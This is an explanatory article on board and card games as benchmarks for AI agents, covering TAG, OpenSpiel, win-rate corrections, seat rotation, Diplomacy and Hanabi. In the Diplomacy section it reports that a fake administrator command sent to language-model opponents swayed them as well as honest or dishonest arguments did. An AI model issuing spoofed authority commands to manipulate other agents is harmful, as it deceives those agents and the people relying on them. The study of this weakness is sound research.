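# Tabletop and board games as benchmarks for AI agents: baselines, fair comparison and the limits of win rates

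## How a board game becomes a test for an AI agent

Researchers test AI on board and card games by having programs play many matches and counting the wins. Any program that chooses moves in these games is an agent, whether it uses search, a trained neural network, fixed rules or a language model. An agent usually plays against a baseline, meaning a fixed reference opponent, and the result is the percentage of matches it wins.

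Board games are practical tests because their rules are explicit, a computer can store and update a position, and anyone can check who won. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give these reasons for testing on strategy board games in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*. Unlike a list of exam questions, a game also has an opponent with its own goals, whose moves change what the agent can do next. The drawback is that a game's difficulty depends on the opponent, whereas everyone who sits an exam gets the same questions.

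### One turn of Love Letter

*Design and Implementation of TAG* (Gaina, Balla and colleagues, 2020) describes the Tabletop Games framework (TAG), a collection of games for AI research from Queen Mary University of London. The paper includes much of the code for Love Letter, a card game for two to four players that is small enough that a reader can follow how the software runs it.

Each player holds one card. On their turn, a player draws a second card, plays one of the two and carries out its effect. Playing a Guard lets the player name a card, and an opponent who holds that card drops out of the round. Playing a Priest lets the player look at an opponent's hand. The last player left, or the one with the highest card when the deck runs out, wins the round. The first player to win enough rounds wins the game.

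In a two-player game, for example, the agent might hold a Priest and have just drawn a Guard. The software stores the full state: both hands, the order of the draw pile, the discards, the cards set aside during setup, and the number of rounds each player has won.

The agent gets an observation instead, the part of the state that its player may see. TAG builds it by copying the state for that player. The copy keeps the agent's own cards and the discards as they are, but the code shuffles the draw pile, the face-down card and the opponent's hand together and deals them back out. The result looks like a complete position, though the opponent's card in it is a random guess.

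The agent receives the observation together with a list of every move the rules allow in that position. In the 2020 code, a Priest adds one move per opponent, and a Guard adds one per opponent for each of the eight card types. That makes nine moves here, or 27 with three opponents still in the round. Drawing a card also counts as a move, but there is only one way to do it, and TAG calls on an agent only when it has at least two moves to choose from. When Gaina and colleagues ran 1,000 games with random players at each table size, an average game of Love Letter went through the main loop about 109 times but required only 53 decisions.

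Suppose the agent plays the Guard and names the Baron, another of the eight cards. That move goes to the forward model, the part of the game software that takes a state and a move and returns the next state. The forward model puts the Guard on the discard pile, compares the named card with the opponent's card, removes the opponent from the round if the two match, checks whether the round or the game is over, and passes the turn. The loop then repeats from the new state, with a new observation for the next player, until the game ends and the software records the result.

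TAG also gives agents the forward model, so they can try moves on their own copy of the game before choosing one. The model runs about a million calls a second for Love Letter and about a hundred thousand for Pandemic, a much larger game. An agent can't use its copy to find out what an opponent holds, though, because the hidden cards in the copy are reshuffled. If it tries a Guard in Love Letter, its guess is checked against the card the shuffle dealt, not the one in the opponent's hand.

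OpenSpiel, a library that began at DeepMind, runs much the same loop but treats chance as a player. OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) has a short example with Kuhn poker, a simplified two-player poker game. The program repeats the loop until the game reaches a final state. When chance moves next, the program draws a card at the proper probabilities. Otherwise, a player picks a legal move and the program applies it.

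*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a game as having *n* players plus chance, a set of actions, and a set of histories. A history *h* is the sequence of all actions since the start, including chance's. A function τ(*h*) gives the player who acts next. Some histories are terminal, and for each terminal history *z* a utility function *u*(*z*) gives every player a number, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The history corresponds to TAG's full state. The formalism groups histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, and the player must choose in the same way throughout each group.

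### The agents

During the game, search agents use the forward model to simulate possible continuations and choose the move that leads to the best results. The standard method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible moves from many simulated continuations. Search agents need no training, but they cannot run without a forward model.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs most of its computation before the game, during training. The policy is a function, normally a neural network, that takes an observation and returns a probability for each move. The agent plays many games, and training shifts the probabilities towards moves that earned reward. Networks need an output of fixed size, so PyTAG, TAG's Python interface for training such agents, gives the network one output for every move possible in the game, 68 in Love Letter. An action mask, a row of ones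 and zeros, rules out moves that are currently illegal.

Such a learner needs an opponent. In *PyTAG*, Balla, Long and colleagues (2023) trained their first agents directly against simple baselines. In four-player games, one learner played against three copies of the same baseline. A learner trained this way can become good at beating that one opponent and little else. In Tic-Tac-Toe, these agents won nearly every game against the opponents they had trained on, but the skill did not carry over to a tree-search opponent.

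Balla, Long and colleagues (2024), in *PyTAG*, switched to self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. They drew opponents from a pool of the agent's last ten saved versions, adding a new version every 100,000 steps. The opponent changed every 20,000 steps, with an even chance each time of being the newest version. They mixed new and old opponents because an agent that meets only its newest self may settle on one peculiar strategy, while one that meets only old versions faces opponents that are too easy to beat. Since both sides improve together in self-play, the win rate in most games stays near 50% whether or not the agent is getting better, so the team had to pause training regularly to test the agent against outside baselines.

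Rule-based agents follow instructions that a person wrote for that specific game. The simplest baseline picks a legal move at random.

A language model plays through a harness, the software that gives it the game state, tools and memory and reads its moves, so the test measures the harness as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 pairings of model and harness in 480 three-player matches across ten German-style strategy games. Qwen3.8-Max finished ahead of 70.2% of its opponents in Qwen Code, its maker's own harness, and ahead of 58.3% in another harness, OpenCode.

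### Win rate and even share

A win rate is the number of games an agent won divided by the number it played, but it also needs a rule for draws. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) and *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) both count a draw as half a win. Not every paper does, and the choice can greatly change the result. The 2024 PyTAG agent won 5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games against tree search and drew about 90%. Its win rate is 5% if only wins count, which makes it look badly beaten, but about 50% if each draw counts as half a win. Perfect play in Tic-Tac-Toe always ends in a draw, so 50% is the best possible score against a perfect opponent.

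The number of players matters just as much. If *n* equally good players take equal turns in the better seats and each game has exactly one winner, each player can expect to win 1/*n* of the games in the long run. This even-share win rate is 50% for two players, 33.3% for three and 25% for four. An agent that wins 28% of its games is therefore well below an even share at a two-player table but slightly above it at a four-player table.

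In four-player Love Letter, the self-play agent of Balla and colleagues won 28% of its games against three opponents that moved at random. The agent may have learned a little, but over only 100 games, luck alone could explain a result three points above the even share of 25%. A second version, rewarded for its running score instead of the final result, won 42% of its four-player games and 75% of its two-player games. Relative to an even share, it did slightly better with four players, since 42% is about 1.7 times the even share of 25% and 75% is 1.5 times the even share of 50%. These ratios are rough, because an agent in a two-player game can never exceed twice its share, but they are a fairer comparison than the raw percentages.

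Zhang and colleagues score an agent by the share of opponents it finishes ahead of. An agent that is level with its opponents scores 50% at any table size, so the score needs no adjustment for the number of players. Cooperative games like Pandemic have no even share of wins to compare against, because the players win or lose together.

After these corrections, a win rate still depends on the opponent. In two-player Love Letter, the agent trained only on wins and losses won 80% of its games against an opponent that moves at random, 22% against one that looks one move ahead, and 17% against tree search.

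### From one game to many

For decades, each game program was written for a single game. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then through the dan grades. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), GNU Go, which relied on hand-made heuristics, played at around 10 kyu, and programs using Monte Carlo search reached 2 to 3 dan within a few years. This kind of progress is easy to interpret because human players already had a ranking system. But a chess program cannot play checkers, and much of a traditional chess program consists of its programmers' knowledge of chess.

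General game playing was meant to remove that advantage. Jacques Pitrat published on the idea in 1968, and a Stanford project ran yearly competitions from 2005 to 2016 in which programs had to play each game from rules given in a formal language.

Later frameworks put many games behind one programming interface. Ludii has over 1,000 board and puzzle games for 1 to 16 players, each written in a compact description language. According to *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), testing agents across them is slow, and many games need a turn limit to guarantee that they end. OpenSpiel was released in 2019 with just over 20 games, and its *Available games* list now has about 75 entries, from chess and Go to Kuhn poker and single-player puzzles. Lanctot and colleagues compared OpenSpiel's aim to that of general game playing, but with an emphasis on learning instead of competition.

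TAG, which appeared in 2020, focused on modern designer games sold in shops, such as Pandemic and later Catan. Balla and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neither OpenSpiel nor Ludii could accommodate games that complex. This is the opinion of researchers on a rival project, and Ludii's language does cover chance, hidden information and simultaneous moves.

In the Tabletop Games Framework (TAG), a new game needs two main pieces of code, a game state and a forward model. TAG provides ready-made tokens, dice, cards, counters and boards, and decks with shuffling and drawing built in. An agent needs only one function, which receives an observation and the available moves and returns a move, so the same agent can play any game in the collection. The collection started with seven games. The project site's undated list has 25 finished games, including Terraforming Mars and Puerto Rico, and three in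 progress. Diego Perez-Liebana, one of the framework's authors, now puts the number at "dozens" on his page *Tabletop Games Framework (TAG)*, so 25 is a minimum rather than a current count.

TAG also logs what happens during play, which lets researchers describe a game before they test anyone on it. One logged quantity is the branching factor, the number of different states that a player's moves can lead to from the current one. Another is hidden information, the percentage of components (cards, tokens and so on) that the player to move cannot see. Gaina and colleagues took these averages for the seven launch games, with random players and 1,000 games at each table size:

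| Game | Branching factor | Hidden components | Decisions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.79 | 0% | 7 |
| Love Letter | 10.78 | 63% | 53 |
| Uno | 4.32 | 92% | 194 |
| Virus! | 11.03 | 89% | 317 |
| Exploding Kittens | 4.99 | 85% | 52 |
| Colt Express | 5.46 | 88% | 92 |
| Pandemic | 17.97 | 65% | 109 |

These numbers come from random play, which visibly affects some of them. Virus! needed a cap of 100 rounds because random play can go on forever, and competent players would presumably finish in far fewer than 317 decisions. Averages also hide changes during a game. In Uno, for example, players have more moves to choose from as their hands grow. Even so, the games clearly can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Uno has the smallest branching factor of the seven, smaller than that of Tic-Tac-Toe, but the most hidden information.

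## What hidden information, turn order, chance and alliances add to the test

Hidden cards, unusual turn orders, dice and shifting alliances each test an agent differently, and each changes what a win rate means. A game that hides more is not necessarily harder to reason about. Uno hides more of its components than Love Letter does, but its players mostly match colours and numbers and seldom need to know what the others hold. In Love Letter, a correct guess about one card knocks an opponent out.

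### Hidden information

Game theorists call a group of states that a player cannot tell apart an information set. Love Letter is small enough that we can count the states in one. The game has 16 cards: five Guards, two each of the Priest, Baron, Handmaid and Prince, and one each of the King, Countess and Princess. In a two-player game, the players set aside one card face down and three face up. Suppose the agent moves first, holds a Priest and a Guard, and sees two more Guards and a Handmaid face up. It cannot see the other eleven cards: one in the opponent's hand, one face down and nine in the draw pile. The unseen Guards, Barons and Princes come in identical pairs, so the information set contains 11!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 4,989,600 states, one for each distinct order of the eleven cards.

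For this move, only the opponent's card matters. Two of the eleven unseen cards are Barons, so a Guard that names the Baron has a 2/11 chance (about 18%) of succeeding. The Priest does no damage, but it shows the agent the opponent's card. The opponent then draws a card and plays one of its two cards face up, so the agent can tell whether the card it saw is still there. If it is, the Guard will succeed next turn, unless the opponent has just played a Handmaid, which protects its owner. An agent that rates moves by their immediate effect on the table would give the Priest no value.

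In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board, and the opponent learns a piece's type only in combat. Because players choose their arrangements, the likely places for the flag depend on the opponent's habits, whereas a shuffle makes every order of the Love Letter deck equally likely. An agent that has learned an opponent's habits will do well against others who share them and worse against one that varies its set-up. Its win rate therefore partly measures how well its guesses fit the opponents in the test.

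Agents also have to keep their own secrets. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models on 22 social games in which the rules alone decide the outcome. In one of these, Chameleon, every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and then the group discusses who the Chameleon is and votes. Five of the ten models gave the word itself as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, usually while explaining why someone's clue fitted. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the word, and it guessed correctly in 63% of games where someone had named the word, compared with 15% where nobody had. Many of the Chameleon's wins therefore came from its opponents' carelessness. The prompt may have contributed, since it did not warn the other players that the Chameleon could read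 their messages.

### Whose turn it is

Balla and colleagues describe turn order with a function T(*i*|*s*), which gives the player *i* who must act in state *s*. In chess, the function alternates between two players. In Exploding Kittens, it is more complicated because players may play as many cards as they like on their turn before drawing one, and anyone who draws an Exploding Kitten without a defensive card is out.

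Suppose Ann plays a card that forces Ben to give her a card of his choice. Anyone holding a Nope card may cancel this, and another Nope can cancel the first, so the software has to give players a chance to respond before Ann's card takes effect. If the demand stands, the decision passes to Ben, who picks a card to give up, and then returns to Ann, who can play again or draw. PyTAG includes the current phase of the game in the agent's observation to help it tell whether it is taking its own turn or reacting to someone else's.

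According to Balla and colleagues, the two standard mathematical models assume either strict turn-taking or simultaneous moves. The turn-taking model is a little more flexible than that. OpenSpiel uses it with a function τ(*h*) that can give the next move to any player after any history, so it can represent an out-of-turn play such as a Nope. In practice, though, many learning programs expect players to act in a fixed rotation, or all at once at every step. A player can also gain or lose points during someone else's turn. PyTAG holds such a reward back until the player's next decision or the end of the game, which makes it harder for a learner to work out which of its moves earned the points.

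In Diamant, players exploring a mine decide simultaneously and in secret whether to stay or leave. A program can ask them one at a time as long as it hides the answers until everyone has chosen. The last player's information set then contains every possible combination of the earlier answers, so answering last gives no advantage.

*MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, uses a more general function that returns the set of players who must act. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, the set always contains both players. In Secret Mafia, it contains every survivor by day, but only the mafia and the players with special roles at night. The competition drew 944 agents, most of them built on language models, from 76 teams.

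Many agents tried moves that the rules did not allow. In the final stage, 50.3% of the 882 Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The errors included 45 attempts to protect a player who was already out. These errors distorted the ranking. The top-ranked agent among those limited to small models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 of its games ended because an opponent forfeited. Secret Mafia games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game. In Codenames, a word-guessing game for two teams, an illegal clue ends the game at once. Opponents of the leading small-model agent lost this way in 34 of 69 games.

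The organisers suggest a rule of thumb: if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before half the normal game length, the ranking mostly reflects who survived the others' mistakes, not strategy. A low error count can also mislead. Their three-player Prisoner's Dilemma recorded no errors because the software replaced every invalid answer with "cooperate", which made a malfunctioning agent act like a trusting one that its opponents could exploit.

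### Chance

Random events test an agent only if it can respond to them or plan for them. The opening deal comes before any decision, so it helps or hurts the agent without testing it. When the agent chooses a move, it already knows which card it drew at the start of the turn, but it has to weigh the odds to plan for a later draw or dice roll.

Diamant shows how such a calculation works. Its deck has 15 treasures and 15 hazards, with three copies of each of five hazards. When a second copy of the same hazard appears, everyone still in the mine loses the gems they have collected on that trip. Suppose the players have turned over three treasures and two different hazards. Of the 25 cards left, four match a hazard already on the table, so the next card has a 4/25, or 16%, chance of ending the trip. An agent carrying 12 gems therefore has an expected loss of 12 × 0.16 = 1.92 gems from staying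 for one more card.

Twelve of the 25 remaining cards are treasures. If each is worth eight gems, the next card brings in an average of 8 × 12/25 = 3.84 gems, shared among the players in the mine. An agent alone in the mine should stay, since it expects to gain 3.84 gems and lose 1.92. With one other player there, its share falls to 1.92 and it breaks even. With three others, its share is 0.96 and it should leave. The agent can calculate the odds exactly, but its best choice still depends on what the other players secretly decide.

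The best choice in Diamant also depends on the score. A player who is 20 gems behind in the last round should stay even when staying loses gems on average, because going home safely guarantees defeat. Balla and colleagues list Diamant among the games with deceptive scoring, in which an agent that always takes the best immediate reward can play badly.

In Catan, dice rolls decide which parts of the board produce resources. On average, 6 and 8 each come up five times in 36 rolls, while 2 and 12 each come up once. Building next to a 6 and an 8 is therefore a good decision even if neither number comes up all game. If the player loses that game, their win rate still falls, so it takes many games to separate good decisions from luck.

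### Three or more players

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result. Suppose that when both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the agent expects a result of *v* and its opponent expects −*v*. The opponent cannot expect more than −*v* by switching strategies, so the agent cannot expect less than *v*. If the two sides also alternate seats, the agent will score at least 50% in the long run against any opponent.

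With three players, the last step of that argument fails. Suppose Ann and Ben each have nine points, Cleo has five, and the game is nearly over. Ann can end it immediately, and a die will settle the tie: she wins on a 1 or a 2, and Ben wins on anything else. Or she can pass, and Cleo takes the final turn, in which she must remove one point from either Ann or Ben. Cleo cannot win, but she decides who does. Players call this kingmaking. Ann's chance of winning depends on both choices:

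| Ann's choice | Cleo takes a point from Ann | Cleo flips a coin | Cleo takes a point from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pass | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If Ann expects Cleo to flip a coin, she should pass. Those two choices form an equilibrium, because Ann would do worse by ending the game and Cleo loses whatever she does. But Cleo can also take the point from Ann every time without doing any worse herself. Ann's equilibrium strategy then wins 0% of the time, although she could have secured 33% by ending the game. Equilibrium play in a three-player game does not protect a player whose opponents cooperate (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2021, *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces*), and in this game Cleo can make Ann lose without any cooperation.

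Ann's win rate therefore depends on Cleo's habits as well as on her own skill. If Cleo is a baseline program that breaks ties between moves by picking the first on the list, it will always take the point from the same seat, which lowers that seat's win rate however well the agent there plays.

Search agents have to assume how players like Cleo will act. One common method, MaxN, assumes every player tries to maximise their own result, which doesn't predict what someone who has already lost will do. Another, Paranoid, assumes everyone else is trying to hurt the searching player, so a Paranoid agent playing as Ann would end the game. Neither assumption is always better. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier work in which Paranoid search did better in four-player chess and MaxN in three-player Chinese checkers.

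Some modern board games, which hobbyists call multiplayer solitaire, avoid most of these problems because players barely affect one another. Goodman and colleagues compared eight TAG games with two, three and four players. The number of players had no general effect across the collection, but it significantly changed the character of some games. Whether a two-player result holds with four players may therefore depend on the game.

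### Deals and hidden teams

Trading in Catan depends on having more than two players. A player with spare wool who needs brick can swap with a player who has spare brick and needs wool, and both gain on the players who did not trade. With only two players, any deal that improves one side's chances of winning reduces the other's, so one of them should refuse. Whether a test measures trading skill also depends on the opponents. If they refuse every offer, a good negotiator looks the same as a bad one, and if they accept every offer, the agent can win through lopsided trades.

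A deal can also raise a player's score while making a win less likely. In Sheriff of Nottingham, a SocialGym game, merchants carry goods past a sheriff, who can inspect their bags or take a bribe to let them through. GPT-5-mini inspected 20% of bags offered with a bribe and 36% of those without, while GPT-4o inspected 29% with a bribe and 69% without. The sheriff earned an average of 3.96 gold from a bribe and 3.16 from an inspection. But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the player with the most gold wins. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the ten models overall, inspected 84% of the bribed bags and ranked first in this game.

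He and colleagues conclude that no model is best at everything. Each model played most games only 54 times, so a surprising result in one game could be partly luck. When the researchers ranked the models on two random halves of the data, the rankings agreed well for most groups of games but only moderately for economic games (0.68) and alliance games (0.55).

In The Resistance, a few secret Spies sit among the loyal players and try to sabotage missions. In a study by He and colleagues, one model played every seat on a team, each pair of models met equally often on each side, and each model had a separate Elo rating for each side (higher is stronger). GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models on the Resistance side, with a rating of 1296, but its Spy rating of 1076 was only near the middle. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar Spy rating of 1050 and the worst Resistance rating, 603. A single rating for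 the whole game would hide these differences between the two sides.

The mix of roles also affects the overall win rate. In *MINDGAMES*, one team reported that its agents won 88–96% of their Secret Mafia games as mafia, while an early version won only 16% as villagers. Suppose an agent wins 90% of games as mafia and 16% on the village side. If roles follow the game's rules, with two mafia among six players, it wins about 41% overall. If the tester assigns it to each side equally often, it wins 53% without playing any better.

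### Diplomacy: one against six

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret, and the orders all take effect at once. A unit usually needs support from another to push out a defender, so players need allies, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. Players can send messages in the full-press version, but in the no-press version they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

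Many games of Diplomacy end in a draw, and researchers often split the point using sum-of-squares scoring, in which each player gets the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three players finish with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 289/438, 100/438 and 49/438, or about 66%, 23% and 11%. An even share among seven players is 1/7, or 14.3%.

Diplomacy has seven seats, so researchers usually compare two agents by playing one copy of agent A against six copies of agent B, and then one copy of B against six of A. In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested their agent DORA this way in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. DORA learned entirely through self-play, whereas DipNet learned by imitating human players, and SearchBot added search to a policy learned from human games. The team also trained a fourth agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, by reinforcement learning,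 starting from a network trained on human games.

| Agent A | Agent B | One A against six B: A's score | One B against six A: B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

In the first three rows, A scores above an even share (14.3%) when it is alone and B scores far below it, so A is clearly stronger. In the last three rows, each agent scores below an even share when it is alone, which could not happen in a two-player game. Even two copies of DORA that differed only in their random starting point did badly when they played with each other.

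Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with Diplomacy's support rule. A move and its support have to match exactly, and often several arrangements are equally good. A group that has settled on one arrangement plays well together, but an outsider who expects another gets no support. Each arrangement can be an equilibrium, but a mix of two is not. The same training method beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, scoring 87% over 26 games, so the problem comes from having more players.

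When SearchBot scores 1.1% against six DORAs, the DORAs share the remaining 98.9%, or about 16.5% each, which is only slightly above an even share. The result shows that six DORAs can shut out a different agent, but not how well DORA plays against other opponents. SearchBot had done very well against other opponents. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), it averaged 26.6% in anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website and ranked 17th of 901 players there. The tournament in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) also hid which players were agents, partly because people might otherwise have teamed up to eliminate them.

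In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for no-press Diplomacy and tested it against a mixed pool of opponents, first with search switched off for every agent. It outperformed Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent, with 1.5% as much training data. A mixed pool reduces the risk that an agent succeeds only because it suits one kind of opponent, though the result still depends on which agents are in the pool.

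In full-press Diplomacy, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) always had the tested model play France and six copies of one small model, Devstral-Small, play the other countries. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also had one language model play France, against six neutral agents. Fixing the seat and the opponents removes a lot of random variation, but the result then applies only to playing France against those opponents.

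Duffy and colleagues played 20 games per model and scored each game on how long the model survived and how much it controlled, with a bonus for an early win. When players could negotiate, OpenAI's o3 finished only 0.65 points ahead of Kimi-K2, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.79). Without negotiation, its lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory, but they did not test this directly.

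When an agent negotiates with six copies of one model, its results also depend on how easily that model is persuaded. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had various models try to persuade players controlled by Mistral-Small, another small model. A fake administrator command worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and it shifted allegiances more than twice as far. A model could do well against six identical opponents by finding a trick that would fail against more careful ones.

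### Hanabi: playing with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which two to five players build sequences of cards. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so the players rely on a limited supply of hints. Researchers report the team's average score. The highest possible score is 25, though some shuffles make it unreachable.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, an agent that plays with copies of itself can develop private conventions, such as a hint about a card's colour that secretly means "play your newest card". Specialised agents have reached an average of 24.61 out of 25 this way. A self-play score therefore shows how well an agent can coordinate with itself. To test whether it can work with others, researchers use cross-play, which pairs it with partners it did not train with.

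People are the most interesting partners, but they are slow and expensive. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built substitutes by training networks on more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Each tested agent played 1,000 games with these human-like partners, except for the language model, which played 100. These were the average scores for two players:

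| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The human-like networks with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid private conventions | 21.04 | 22 |
| Ordinary self-play training | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the human conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 |

In this test, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, and DeepSeek-R1's median of 0 means that at least half of its games ended that way. Scores were high when the conventions matched, so the average combines high scores with zeros. Dizdarević and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 did better with three players, averaging 14.62, which was higher than any other method they tested in three-player games under the challenge's limits.

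Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with 10 games for each team size. The best averaged about 15–18 points, compared with roughly 18–23 for experienced people. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because teams here keep their points when they run out of lives. The protocol can affect scores substantially. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in this study's two-player games but 6 in SPIN-Bench.

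Unfamiliar partners seem to hurt language models less than they hurt specialised agents. In Hanabi games run by Ramesh and colleagues, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with copies of itself. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. This is probably because both models learned about Hanabi from similar human writing, whereas separately trained agents invent their own signals. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one pair of models.

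Copies of one model may have an edge in team games. In *GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a person and a friend lost two of three Codenames matches against teams of language models. The researchers suggested that two copies of one model can predict each other's thinking better than two friends can. Three matches are weak evidence, but SocialGym also fills a whole team with one model, so its team ratings could include the same advantage.

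The choice of partners also affects an average cross-play score. *The Convention Gap* (2026) includes results for seven simple Hanabi agents in all 49 ordered pairings, with 100 games per pairing. The best agent, Piers, averaged 17.6 with itself but 13.4 over all its games. Part of the drop came from a reckless agent called Flawed, which averaged 0.2. Without its games with Flawed, Piers would average almost 16.

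*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that an agent's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi only weakly to moderately predicted how much people liked playing with it. The score that the person and the agent achieved together was also a weak predictor.

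## Seats, luck and the number of games needed

An agent can win a match because it had the better seat or drew better cards. A tester can cancel most of the seat's effect by planning who sits where. Card luck is harder to remove, and the luck that remains determines how many games a test needs.

### Seat rotation

The player who moves first in Connect Four can always win on the standard board by making no mistakes. Most first-move advantages are smaller. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that the first player won 61.6% of games of Dark Hex, in which players cannot see each other's stones. Moving first can also be a disadvantage. Goodman and colleagues had three copies of a search agent play Catan for *Seeding for Success*, and the copy that moved first won only 22% of the games, compared with an even share of 33.3%.

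With two agents, the usual remedy for first-move advantage is to have each agent move first in half the games and average its two scores, as Althoefer (2010) does in *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*. Two equal agents that each score 62% moving first and 38% moving second would then both average 50%.

Giving each of *n* agents every seat equally often takes at least *n* seatings. Four agents can play in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, but B then always moves straight after A. This matters in games like Seven Wonders, where players pass cards to their neighbours and buy resources from them. If A carelessly passes on good cards, the same neighbour benefits in all four matches. Playing every order removes this problem, but there are *n*! orders: 6 for three agents, 24 for four and 5,040 for the seven players of Diplomacy.

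Filling several seats with copies of the same agent reduces the number of different seatings. With one agent against three copies of a baseline, there are only four, so a simple rotation covers them all. With two copies each of two agents, there are six.

There can also be too many line-ups to play each one many times. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 16 algorithms, which could fill four seats in 16⁴ = 65,536 ways, or 3,876 line-ups if seat order is ignored. Seats were assigned at random, and the target was about 17,100 games per environment, or between four and five per line-up. Random seating is fair on average over the whole test, but in any one line-up an agent could easily get the first seat twice or never, so the result for a single line-up means little.

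### A ranking that changed with the seats

Without rotation, earlier seats have an advantage in Official International Mahjong, a four-player game in which players draw and discard tiles and the first to complete a hand worth at least eight points wins. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues had four copies of the AI that won a 2022 competition play 557,056 games. The copies differed only in seat. From first seat to last, they won 26.19%, 25.21%, 23.85% and 22.45% of the games (each ±0.11 percentage points), and their average scores were 1.0, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1 points.

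Wang and colleagues then ranked the competition's top four agents in two ways. In the first test, the agents played each deal in all 24 seatings, with the same starting hands and the same tiles to draw. They did this for 1,024 deals, or 24,576 games. In the second test, each agent kept one seat throughout and the agents played each deal only once. The last two agents swapped places:

| Agent | Average score over all 24 seatings | Fixed seat | Average score in the fixed seat | After compensation |
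|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 | First | 3.323 | 2.323 |
| 2 | 0.215 | Second | −0.048 | −0.448 |
| 3 | −0.422 | Fourth | −1.705 | −0.605 |
| 4 | −0.627 | Third | −1.570 | −1.270 |

Agent 3 did worse than Agent 4 in the second test because it had the worst seat at the table. The last column applies a correction that Wang and colleagues borrowed from Go, where the player who moves second receives extra points. In each game, the correction subtracts 1.0 and 0.4 points from the first two seats and adds 0.3 and 1.1 to the last two. These adjustments are the four seats' average scores in the 557,056 games, with the signs reversed. The corrected scores put the agents back in the order from the first test.

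The corrected scores are still far from those in the first test. Agent 1, for example, averages 2.323 instead of 0.835. The correction measures what each seat is worth to the champion program when it plays itself, but a weaker agent may gain more or less from the same seat. Wang and colleagues also repeated the second test with four randomly chosen seatings, and in one of them the corrected scores still put two closely matched agents in the wrong order. They designed the correction for people who play a single round online and cannot change seats, so a tester who can replay games does not need it.

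### Replaying the same deal

Bridge tournaments have long used the idea behind the 24 seatings. In duplicate bridge, every table plays the same deals, so a pair with bad cards can lose a hand and still gain points if other pairs lost more with the same cards.

Software makes it easy to repeat a deal. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same shuffles and dice rolls. To play a mirrored pair, the tester runs two games from one seed and swaps the players' seats for the second, so each agent plays both sides of the same deal. With more than two players, the tester replays the deal once for each seating in the rotation.

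An MCTS agent's simulations and the reshuffling of hidden cards both use random numbers, which must not come from the same generator as the game's own shuffles. Otherwise, an agent that thinks for longer changes the next shuffle, so the two mirrored games no longer have the same shuffles. Goodman and colleagues therefore gave separate seeds to the game, the reshuffling of hidden cards and each agent. They checked this by fixing every seed and confirming that the games came out identical.

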